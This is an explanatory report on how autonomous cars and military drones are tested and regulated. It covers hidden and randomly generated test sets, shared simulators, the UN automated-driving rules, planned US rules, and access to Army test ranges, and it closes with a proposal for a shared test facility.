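An evaluator can use all three kinds of test. Developers practise on a *public set*. The evaluator keeps a *hidden set* of similar scenes and creates a *new set* for each round by drawing random values from published ranges. It draws these values after the developer has submitted a fixed version of the software, so nobody can have trained on those exact scenes.

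Scores from different sets of scenes are comparable only if the sets are equally hard. The evaluator can check this by running a reference driver model, such as the UN's, on every set.

| Set | Reference driver | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| Hidden | 91% | 90% | 98% |
| New | 92% | 89% | 89% |

The reference driver does about equally well on all three sets. Car A scores eight points lower on the hidden set than on the public one. Chance could easily explain only about three of those points, so its developer has probably tuned it to the public scenes. Car B does well on the public and hidden sets but not on the new one, so either the hidden scenes have leaked or its developer has learned too much about them from repeated scores. In both cases, 89% is the best estimate of how the car handles this type of scene.

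A developer can train on millions of scenes drawn from the same published ranges as the new test scenes, and its car may become very good at whatever the generator produces. This is good if the ranges match real roads. But if the generator never produces a worker hidden behind a lorry, the score on the new set won't measure how the car handles that danger, and neither will the other two scores. Evaluators therefore need to add situations from field reports, and to put some of them in the hidden set first.

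Some generated scenes will be impossible, such as one with two cars in the same place. The evaluator should set the rules for discarding these scenes before testing the cars. Otherwise, it could discard scenes in which a favoured supplier's car failed.

An evaluator can make a hidden test easier to trust by publishing a digital fingerprint of its scenes beforehand. A program computes this short code from the scene file and a long random number. Any change to the file would change the code, but nobody can work out the scenes from the code. When the evaluator later releases the file and the number, developers can recalculate the code and confirm that they all faced the scenes fixed at the start.

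An evaluator can let a developer contest a failure by releasing that scene and its log, then moving the scene to the public set. Releasing every failure uses up hidden scenes quickly. If five cars each fail 50 scenes out of 500, with no overlap, half the set becomes public in one round. Releasing only disputed failures, up to a fixed number, is more practical. For secret military scenes, an independent reviewer with clearance could examine the dispute and report only whether the test was fair.

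### When everyone uses the same simulator

Errors in a shared simulator affect everyone who relies on it. Suppose ten developers use separate simulators, each with an independent 10% chance of hiding a certain fault, such as a perception failure caused by low sun on a wet road. The chance that at least one developer misses the fault is 65%, but the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they share one simulator, there is a 10% chance that all ten miss it and a 90% chance that nobody does.

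On average, one developer in ten misses the fault with or without sharing, but with sharing, either all of them miss it or none do. On public roads, the same fault in every brand of car could cause many crashes on the same wet evening. A shared fault is worse in war, because an opponent who finds it can use it against every drone at once.

Separate simulators are rarely as independent as this calculation assumes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, far more often than independent errors would produce. Simulators may share a game engine, a textbook tyre model or recorded traffic, in which case two of them can agree and both be wrong.

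Users of a shared simulator can catch some of its errors by rerunning scenes in a second one. If the shared simulator gives the wrong verdict in 2% of scenes, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The second simulator must get that scene right to expose the error, so it should use a different engine and different sensor models where possible. Finding errors that both simulators share requires physical tests.

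Sharing also lets one correction serve every user when somebody finds an error, but the correction casts doubt on past results. If the maintainers discover that the simulator made wet roads grip too well, every car that passed a rain test on the old version needs to be reassessed. The maintainers can warn the affected users only if each result includes the version of the simulator, the map and the sensor models that produced it. The National Academies recommended attaching similar information to shared military models, including their origin, limits and suitable uses.

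### Commercial and publicly owned platforms

Companies such as Applied Intuition sell simulation tools to both carmakers and the US armed forces. A vendor can spread the cost of development over many customers and release improvements quickly. But its customers may be unable to inspect the code, and changing vendor becomes harder as they build up scenarios and results in its formats. Some vendors, including Applied Intuition, also sell autonomy software. An evaluator using such a vendor's simulator would have to be sure it didn't favour the vendor's own product.

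The Department of Defense recommends that evaluators use independent, government-owned simulators, to keep the simulators separate from the developer's aims. Ownership also lets the government decide who gets access and pass a simulator from one programme to the next. But a public project can run years late, as the Joint Simulation Environment did, and its users have no competing supplier to switch to. Open-source simulators such as CARLA are free and open to inspection, but nobody is obliged to validate them for a particular use.

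Even with a government simulator, evaluators need the developer's cooperation to test the real driving software. They must have a copy that runs in the simulator and a description of the software's interfaces, and suppliers may treat both as trade secrets. The guidebook advises programmes to negotiate this access in the contract. CNAS also wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that are hard to test, so that evaluators don't overlook them.

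The most promising arrangement is for public bodies to own the scenarios, threat models and interfaces, and for vendors to compete to build simulators that can use them. An evaluator could then replace a poor simulator without losing its tests, and could run the same scenarios on two simulators to look for errors. US law already requires open, modular designs for major weapons, and the guidebook says standard interfaces should let testers reuse their recording and analysis tools across systems. It also warns that an adversary who learns the standard learns something about the design of every system that uses it.

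## Sharing test sites and dividing work between developers and evaluators

Even with good scenarios and simulators, someone has to run the physical tests, pay for them, keep the data and decide whether the system passes. A developer that does all four can work fast, but outsiders can't tell whether it left out the hard cases. An outside evaluator has less reason to overstate how well the system performs, but it works more slowly and knows less about the software. Developers and evaluators usually share the work.

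### Three ways to divide the work

Under *self-certification*, the developer tests its own system and declares that it meets the rules, as American carmakers do. The best argument for this is speed, because the developer already has the logs, the simulators and the engineers who wrote the software. If it releases new software every week and an outside evaluation takes four weeks, the tested version is four releases old by the time the results arrive. The developer also has to pay for recalls and lawsuits if its declaration proves wrong, but those costs come after somebody has been hurt. Even an honest developer can be mistaken. For example, Waymo itself validated a fix meant to make its cars stop for school buses, but they kept passing stopped buses.

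In an *audit*, an evaluator examines the developer's evidence and repeats a sample of the tests. This method can check a lot of evidence for little money. Suppose the delivery car's developer submits 1,000 test results, and 50 of them record a failure as a pass. An evaluator who repeats 60 tests at random has a 96% chance of picking at least one of these. If only five results are wrong, the chance drops to 27%. A sample can expose widespread errors but will often miss isolated ones, and it provides no information about tests that the developer never ran.

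Repeating a known test also fails if the system can detect the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the standard laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only while it was running, so regulators who repeated the test measured low emissions too. Researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads instead and reported in 2014 that one model had emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

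That discovery is the best argument for *independent tests*, which an outside body chooses and runs. It can look for faults that the developer overlooked or concealed. American law requires something close to this for major weapons. A contractor's employees may not help run the operational tests of their own product, except in jobs they would also do in combat. But an independent tester needs its own site, staff and working copy of the system, and it can rarely afford many runs. A team that can afford only ten drone flights, for example, can't establish 95% reliability.

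| | Self-certification | Audit with repeated tests | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Developer | Developer, then evaluator for a sample | Outside body |
| Who usually pays | Developer | Developer, often through fees | Government, insurers or the public |
| Who sees the raw data | Developer | Developer and evaluator | Outside body, plus whatever the developer releases |
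| Who decides | Developer, subject to later investigation | Evaluator | Outside body or the authority it advises |
| What it tends to miss | Faults the developer didn't look for | Tests the developer left out | Rare faults, because it has few runs |

These arrangements can be combined. The developer is best placed to run the hundreds of thousands of simulations, an evaluator can repeat a random sample of them, and an outside body can use its few physical tests for unannounced versions of the most dangerous situations.

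An evaluator that the developer hires and pays has a reason to be lenient. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In the experiment, some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others might recheck the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution. Testing a car takes more judgement than measuring smoke, so a lenient evaluator probably has more room to favour the developer.

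### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that governments adopted identical rules in two votes, because they belong to two agreements whose memberships partly overlap. Under one of these, a 1958 agreement with 62 members, carmakers can sell a vehicle produced in one member country in the others without further checks. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the new regulation under this agreement as No. 185, which covers vehicles including cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

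The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement. A government that votes for a rule under that agreement has to consider the rule through its domestic procedure, but doesn't have to adopt it.

The head of the drafting group's secretariat expects Regulation 185 to enter into force in January 2027. UN News (2026) gave a much earlier date, about a month after the vote, but January fits the 1958 agreement, which gives governments six months to object to a new regulation. On that timetable, no manufacturer can get an approval under the regulation before 2027.

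Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes several checks that the January draft requires a manufacturer to pass. The first is an audit of its *safety management system*, which covers how it handles safety from development through production to daily use. For the delivery car, an auditor might ask who can block a software release and when that person last did so. The manufacturer also submits a safety case, the car industry's name for an assurance case, which must show that the system meets the requirements and poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive as well as a competent human driver.

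The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that each method is credible. For the simulator, this means comparing its results with physical tests. The authority can then run its own confirmatory tests. It might pick a dozen roadworks scenes from the safety case, repeat them on a track and ride along on public streets.

Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report critical and significant occurrences. Each vehicle must also have a recorder that stores safety data for the authorities. This reporting has the same weakness as California's monthly figures, because a company can report only events that its cars or staff notice.

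Japan's representative explained to the forum that the drafts rely more on management, the safety case and reporting than on strict test methods with pass or fail limits, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, notes that the text took roughly ten years to finish and contains no single "bright-line" measure of performance. This approach suits autonomous systems because no fixed list of track tests could cover every rare case, such as a lorry that hides a worker after the car has stopped.

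The disadvantage is that two authorities can disagree about the same safety case. Under the 1958 agreement, an approval from one country counts in others, so a manufacturer has a reason to apply to the most lenient authority. Guidance with worked examples should narrow the differences. GlobalAutoRegs describes a draft that covers simulation, safety cases and confirmatory tests. The drafters planned to refine it for a meeting in September 2026.

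### The planned American rule

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they have to be able to tell whether a vehicle complies. Federal law therefore requires safety standards to be practicable and use objective terms. NHTSA plans a rule on assessing the performance of automated driving (Regulation Identifier Number 2127-AM99) and is looking for tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable.

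NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described what appears to be the same effort in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (July 2026). The agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". It plans to seek public and industry comment first, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

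An objective test would require the delivery car to stop at least two metres short of the worker, since two people with a tape measure would agree on the result. A requirement to treat the worker considerately would not be objective. The test is practicable if ordinary laboratories can run it at a reasonable cost.

Repeatability is the hardest to achieve. In the pedestrian tests by Fremont and colleagues, the gap between car and dummy varied widely across runs of the same case, partly because a person started the dummy by hand. Better equipment would reduce this variation, but the car's software may also behave differently from run to run. A car that handles a scene correctly nine times in ten has a 73% chance of passing three runs in a row, so the same car could pass in the manufacturer's laboratory and fail in the government's. To come close to Morrison's certainty, the rule would have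 to specify how many runs are required and how many failures are allowed.

Developers are also tempted to train on a fixed test. The 2024 federal standard on automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars partly solves this problem. It requires a car to pass at any speed within set ranges, so a manufacturer can't prepare for just one speed. NHTSA could set similar ranges for the worker's distance, the light and the rain. The manufacturer would then know exactly what the car must do, but not which scene the agency would pick.

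The UN approach is better than the American one at exposing an unsafe organisation, but worse at determining whether a particular car complies. The two are compatible, because a manufacturer could include its American test results in a UN safety case. NHTSA's tests would be more useful if it also collected the safety case, which would show what the manufacturer thinks could go wrong in situations the tests don't cover.

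### Mcity, a shared track for cars

Few companies can afford their own mock town for testing. The University of Michigan opened one, Mcity, in Ann Arbor in 2015. It has 32 acres of streets, junctions, traffic signals and building fronts. Feng and colleagues ran their urban tests there, with a real car driving among simulated vehicles.

Mcity sold access largely through membership. Leading companies in its early consortium each committed $1 million over three years, and affiliates committed $150,000. The university's researchers also use the track, and outside organisations can rent it. In 2022 the US National Science Foundation awarded $5.1 million to let researchers elsewhere run experiments there remotely.

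Membership gives Mcity a steady income and lets competitors share equipment that each would use only occasionally. But the $1 million fee is much harder for a start-up to afford than for a large carmaker. A site that depends on its members' money should also involve a separate evaluator in any verdict on their cars. Mcity doesn't have this conflict of interest because it is a place for development and research.

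### Project Zeus

A British trial brought developers and government testers together. According to the UK government's account, *Project Zeus* (2023), ten small and medium-sized companies worked for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Radnor Range in Wales in October 2023. The Ministry of Defence funded the work through its programme for modernising tests, and the range's operating company managed it.

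The companies built a multi-layered simulation of the range and connected their own models to the ministry's simulation software, T-MASS, which the laboratory let them use. Over three days, they demonstrated how this setup could test uncrewed systems in difficult terrain, bad weather and disrupted satellite navigation, and how live trials could be used to check the simulated results. The ministry considered how quickly the companies connected their models to T-MASS one of the main successes.

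The trial is a good precedent for giving small companies access to government software without making each of them build a simulator. It is weaker evidence that the method judges systems accurately, because the government's account contains no count of how often the simulated and live results agreed.

Working together also helped the companies improve their products, including the range of their radar and radio sensors. Because the people who ran the trial had helped improve what they were testing, a purchase decision would need a second team that had not taken part.

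### Cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office

Each of the American armed forces has its own operational testers. In 1983 Congress added an office above them, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, because it did not trust the services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The office approves test plans for major weapons and reports the results to the defence secretary and to Congress. It also wrote Manual 5000.101, which sets the rules for operational testing of autonomous military systems.

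In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Supporters of the cut can point out that the services still have their own testers and that a second review of the same plan takes time. This argument is stronger for a cheap drone that changes every month than for a fighter aircraft that will serve for 40 years.

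Critics, including Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, argued that the cut would weaken oversight and put troops at risk. The services' testers answer to the same leaders who want the weapon, while the central office can tell Congress about a problem those leaders would rather play down. Autonomous systems add to the office's work because they are updated often, and each time it must work out which old test results still apply.

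A fair test of the redundancy claim would count the serious problems that the central office found and the services' testers missed. If there were few, the office was mostly duplicating the testers' work. Halving the staff without such a count was risky, and the cut came just as the department was starting to apply new rules that few people had experience with.

### Opening the Army's ranges

Small defence companies have had trouble getting range time. Waits, notably at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, could reach 12 to 18 months, according to Breaking Defense's *Army opens ranges in US, Morocco to speed interceptor testing, development* (2026). After a wait that long, a drone developer that updates its software every week would be testing a much newer version than the one it had when it applied.

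In May 2026, U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Industry Partnership Opportunity* (2026) advertised the Army's regular test centres, from Maryland to Alaska and Panama, to companies and universities. In August the Army added a booking website and assigned a person to guide each applicant. The U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026) confirms that applicants need no contract or earlier relationship with the government. The scheme gives priority to drones, defences against drones, long-range weapons and cheap interceptors.

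The Army first opened Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, West Cibola Range in Arizona, Camp Shelby in Mississippi, Camp Grayling in Michigan and a site in Morocco to private industry. Not every site accepts every system. West Cibola, for instance, took only drones and counter-drone equipment at first (Sampson, 2026, *Army opens test ranges to private industry*). In October the Army added two sites in Indiana. One has restricted airspace up to 40,000 feet, and the other has 1,000 acres of reconfigurable urban buildings for testing navigation and tracking (Harper, 2026, *Army designates 2 additional ‘permissive’ sites for commercial vendors*).

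Camp Grayling also lets companies test equipment against jamming like that in Ukraine. Most companies can't arrange this themselves, because the conditions are expensive to reproduce and outdoor jamming needs a place where it won't endanger civil aircraft. The Army scheduled a week of these tests there in September and expected to repeat it every quarter.

#### The 30-day goal

The Army aims to get companies onto a test range within 30 days of a request. In DefenseScoop's *Army attempting to cut tech-testing wait times down to 30 days* (2026), the then Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, applied the goal to any company "capable of getting to a range" and included ranges in the US and abroad. The Army could therefore meet the goal by offering an Ohio start-up a slot in Morocco, even if the company couldn't afford to ship its drone there. The Army doesn't subsidise travel or guarantee a particular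 location or date.

MeriTalk reported that Covenant Industries, the first company through the process, tested a missile in Morocco after 13 days. But the Army had approached Covenant at short notice, so the case is weak evidence of how long a company that joins the queue would wait. *Need range time?* (Myers, 2026) reports that by 18 November officials were saying waits had fallen sharply. The typical wait and the share of applicants turned away would show whether the Army is meeting its goal.

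A better website removes paperwork, but a long wait can be mostly due to a nearly full range. If each test takes seven days, requests arrive at random and tests fill 95% of the available time, the average wait is about nine and a half weeks. If longer working hours shorten each test to six days, the wait drops to about 13 days. Running ranges for up to three shifts a day, as Driscoll hopes, could therefore shorten waits more than the website would, provided new demand doesn't fill the extra time.

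#### Costs and data

Companies in the Army's scheme pay for their own development and travel. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* also requires companies testing at the Defense Department's major ranges to repay all direct costs, such as labour, fuel and damaged equipment. The department may add indirect costs, and it can stop a test that threatens public safety, property or national security. The U.S. Army says private customers at Yuma Proving Ground, who have included Facebook, already paid all the costs of their tests before the new scheme.

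A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Availability of samples, drawings, information, equipment, materials, and certain services*, covers testing services that the government sells at its laboratories and ranges. It caps the fee at the government's direct and indirect costs and bars officials from releasing the results outside the federal government without the customer's consent. The Army has not published the standard terms of its 2026 agreements, so it is unclear which of these rules applies at each site, including National Guard training centres such as Camp Grayling and Camp Shelby.

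The confidentiality provision hides a company's failures from its competitors, but not from officials who might later buy the drone. A company may therefore avoid testing in the conditions it most needs to try. The Army could make this less likely by promising that buyers will not see results from development tests unless the company submits them. But a company could then run 20 trials and submit only the best three, so buyers would still need to run their own tests.

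The Air Force has not opened its ranges in the same way. *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges* (Seck, 2026) reports that the head of its test centre, Brigadier General Mark Massaro, said in October that it was studying the Army's approach. Massaro acknowledged the risk that adversaries could gather information about sensitive equipment during tests, including by flying drones overhead. More visitors would increase that risk at bases that also test secret aircraft. Using separate sites, such as the National Guard camps in the Army's scheme, is a sensible way to limit the risk.

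### Sharing incident data

Sharing a test range doesn't help one developer learn from another's failures. For that, companies have to share incident data, and they worry about trade secrets, lawsuits and, in defence, classified information.

Most of what other developers need isn't secret. After the delivery car's failure at the roadworks, its developer could share a short record stating that the car waited six seconds for a motionless worker and then drove past the raised sign. Another developer could build a test from that without learning how the first car's tracking software works. The record should also include the lighting, the distances and the number of similar encounters in which the car behaved correctly.

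One model comes from aviation, where American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes names before publishing the lessons. The aviation regulator doesn't use the reports to bring cases, except for crimes and accidents, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. Removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but in a city with a single driverless taxi company, readers could still tell which company a report came from.

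Companies can also share totals without revealing their own figures. Suppose three companies had 4, 7 and 2 incidents with school buses. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts. If the first and second companies choose 31, the first and third 12, and the second and third 58, the reports are:

- First company: 4 + 31 + 12 = 47
- Second company: 7 − 31 + 58 = 34
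- Third company: 2 − 12 − 58 = −68

The reports add up to 13, the true total, because the random numbers cancel. Nobody who sees only the three reports can work out any company's count. The same method works for miles driven, so a regulator could calculate a rate for the industry. But the method depends on honest figures, and two companies that share their figures can work out the third's.

| Method | What others learn | Who sees the original | Main weakness |
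|---|---|---|---|
| Published crash reports | A partly blacked-out account | Regulator | Companies often remove the cause |
| Confidential reports to a neutral body | A description without names | Neutral body | Easy to guess the source in a small industry |
| Masked totals | How common a problem is | The company only | No causes, and no check on honesty |
| Rewriting by a cleared reviewer | A less secret version of the scene | Reviewer | The removed detail may have caused the failure |

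The last method suits defence. Intelligence agencies already write less secret summaries of some secret reports so that they can share them with more people. A cleared reviewer could do the same for a drone failure, for instance by reporting that the drone lost its target when two similar heat sources crossed, without naming the vehicles. If the failure depends on the exact heat pattern of one vehicle, developers won't be able to reproduce it from the summary. The reviewer should then tell them that a secret detail matters, so that they don't take a test without the failure as proof that their drone is safe.

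Regulators can require a basic record of every serious event and let companies report the deeper causes confidentially. A purely voluntary scheme will attract the companies with the least to hide, and making all reporting compulsory encourages companies to have lawyers write the reports. A company that reports a near miss before anyone is hurt should get some protection from penalties, but not from an order to repair the fault.

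### How a shared facility could work

The following plan is for a facility that tests delivery cars and small drones for several developers and at least one independent evaluator. Parts of the plan already exist in separate programmes, but combining them is a proposal.

1. The operator defines the *scope*. It lists the speeds, weather, jamming and traffic the site can produce, along with the systems it will accept. The Army's website already lists what each range can handle. The operator should also publish how accurately its equipment works, for example how closely a dummy's movements match the plan. That would be new in the Army's scheme, and it would let users discard results that the equipment can't support.

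2. A public body and the users share the *funding*. Suppose the site costs $5 million a year to keep open and $4,000 for each day of testing. If users had to cover everything, 200 days of bookings would cost $29,000 each and 100 days would cost $54,000 each, so a bad year would raise prices and drive more users away. It is better for the public body to pay the fixed cost and for users to pay the $4,000. American law already allows this split at major military ranges, where only direct costs are compulsory. Evaluators' fees should come from a common pool, as in the Gujarat experiment, which is a precedent from a different field.

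3. One *queue* handles all requests. The Army's single booking site is the precedent. The proposal is to keep a fifth of the time free for urgent safety repairs and for companies with fewer than 50 employees, and to publish the typical wait and the number of refusals every quarter. A developer whose system isn't ready on the day goes to the back.

4. A standard contract settles *data rights* before anyone arrives. The developer keeps its software and the logs of its practice runs. The evaluator gets everything recorded in an official run, including the system's internal states, and keeps it for as long as the system is in use. The confidentiality rule for government testing services is a precedent for protecting practice results. Under a further proposal, a short record of each serious failure would go to all users after 90 days, with a cleared reviewer rewriting it where necessary.

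5. *Version control* ties each result to what the site actually tested. The operator stores a digital fingerprint of the software and notes the sensors, calibration and map. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates in vehicles, already requires manufacturers to track which software affects an approval. After an update, the developer lists its changes and argues which old results still apply. The proposal is to let the evaluator choose the tests to repeat, including a few that the developer considers unaffected.

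6. Rules on *independence* separate help from judgement. Staff who have helped a developer find faults can't evaluate that system for two years, and the operator can't sell autonomy software. The legal limits on contractors in operational tests of major weapons are a precedent. Assigning evaluators at random would be new for autonomous vehicles. It needs at least three qualified teams, which a small country might have to find abroad.

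7. An outside body *audits* the facility every year. It repeats a random sample of official tests, checks the queue for favouritism and sends the same vehicle to a second site to compare results. Testing laboratories accredited under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 already take part in comparisons of this kind. The auditor should also follow the approved systems into service and count the failures that the facility's tests should have caught. If approved cars keep driving past workers at roadworks, the facility has to change its tests and review the approvals it based on them.
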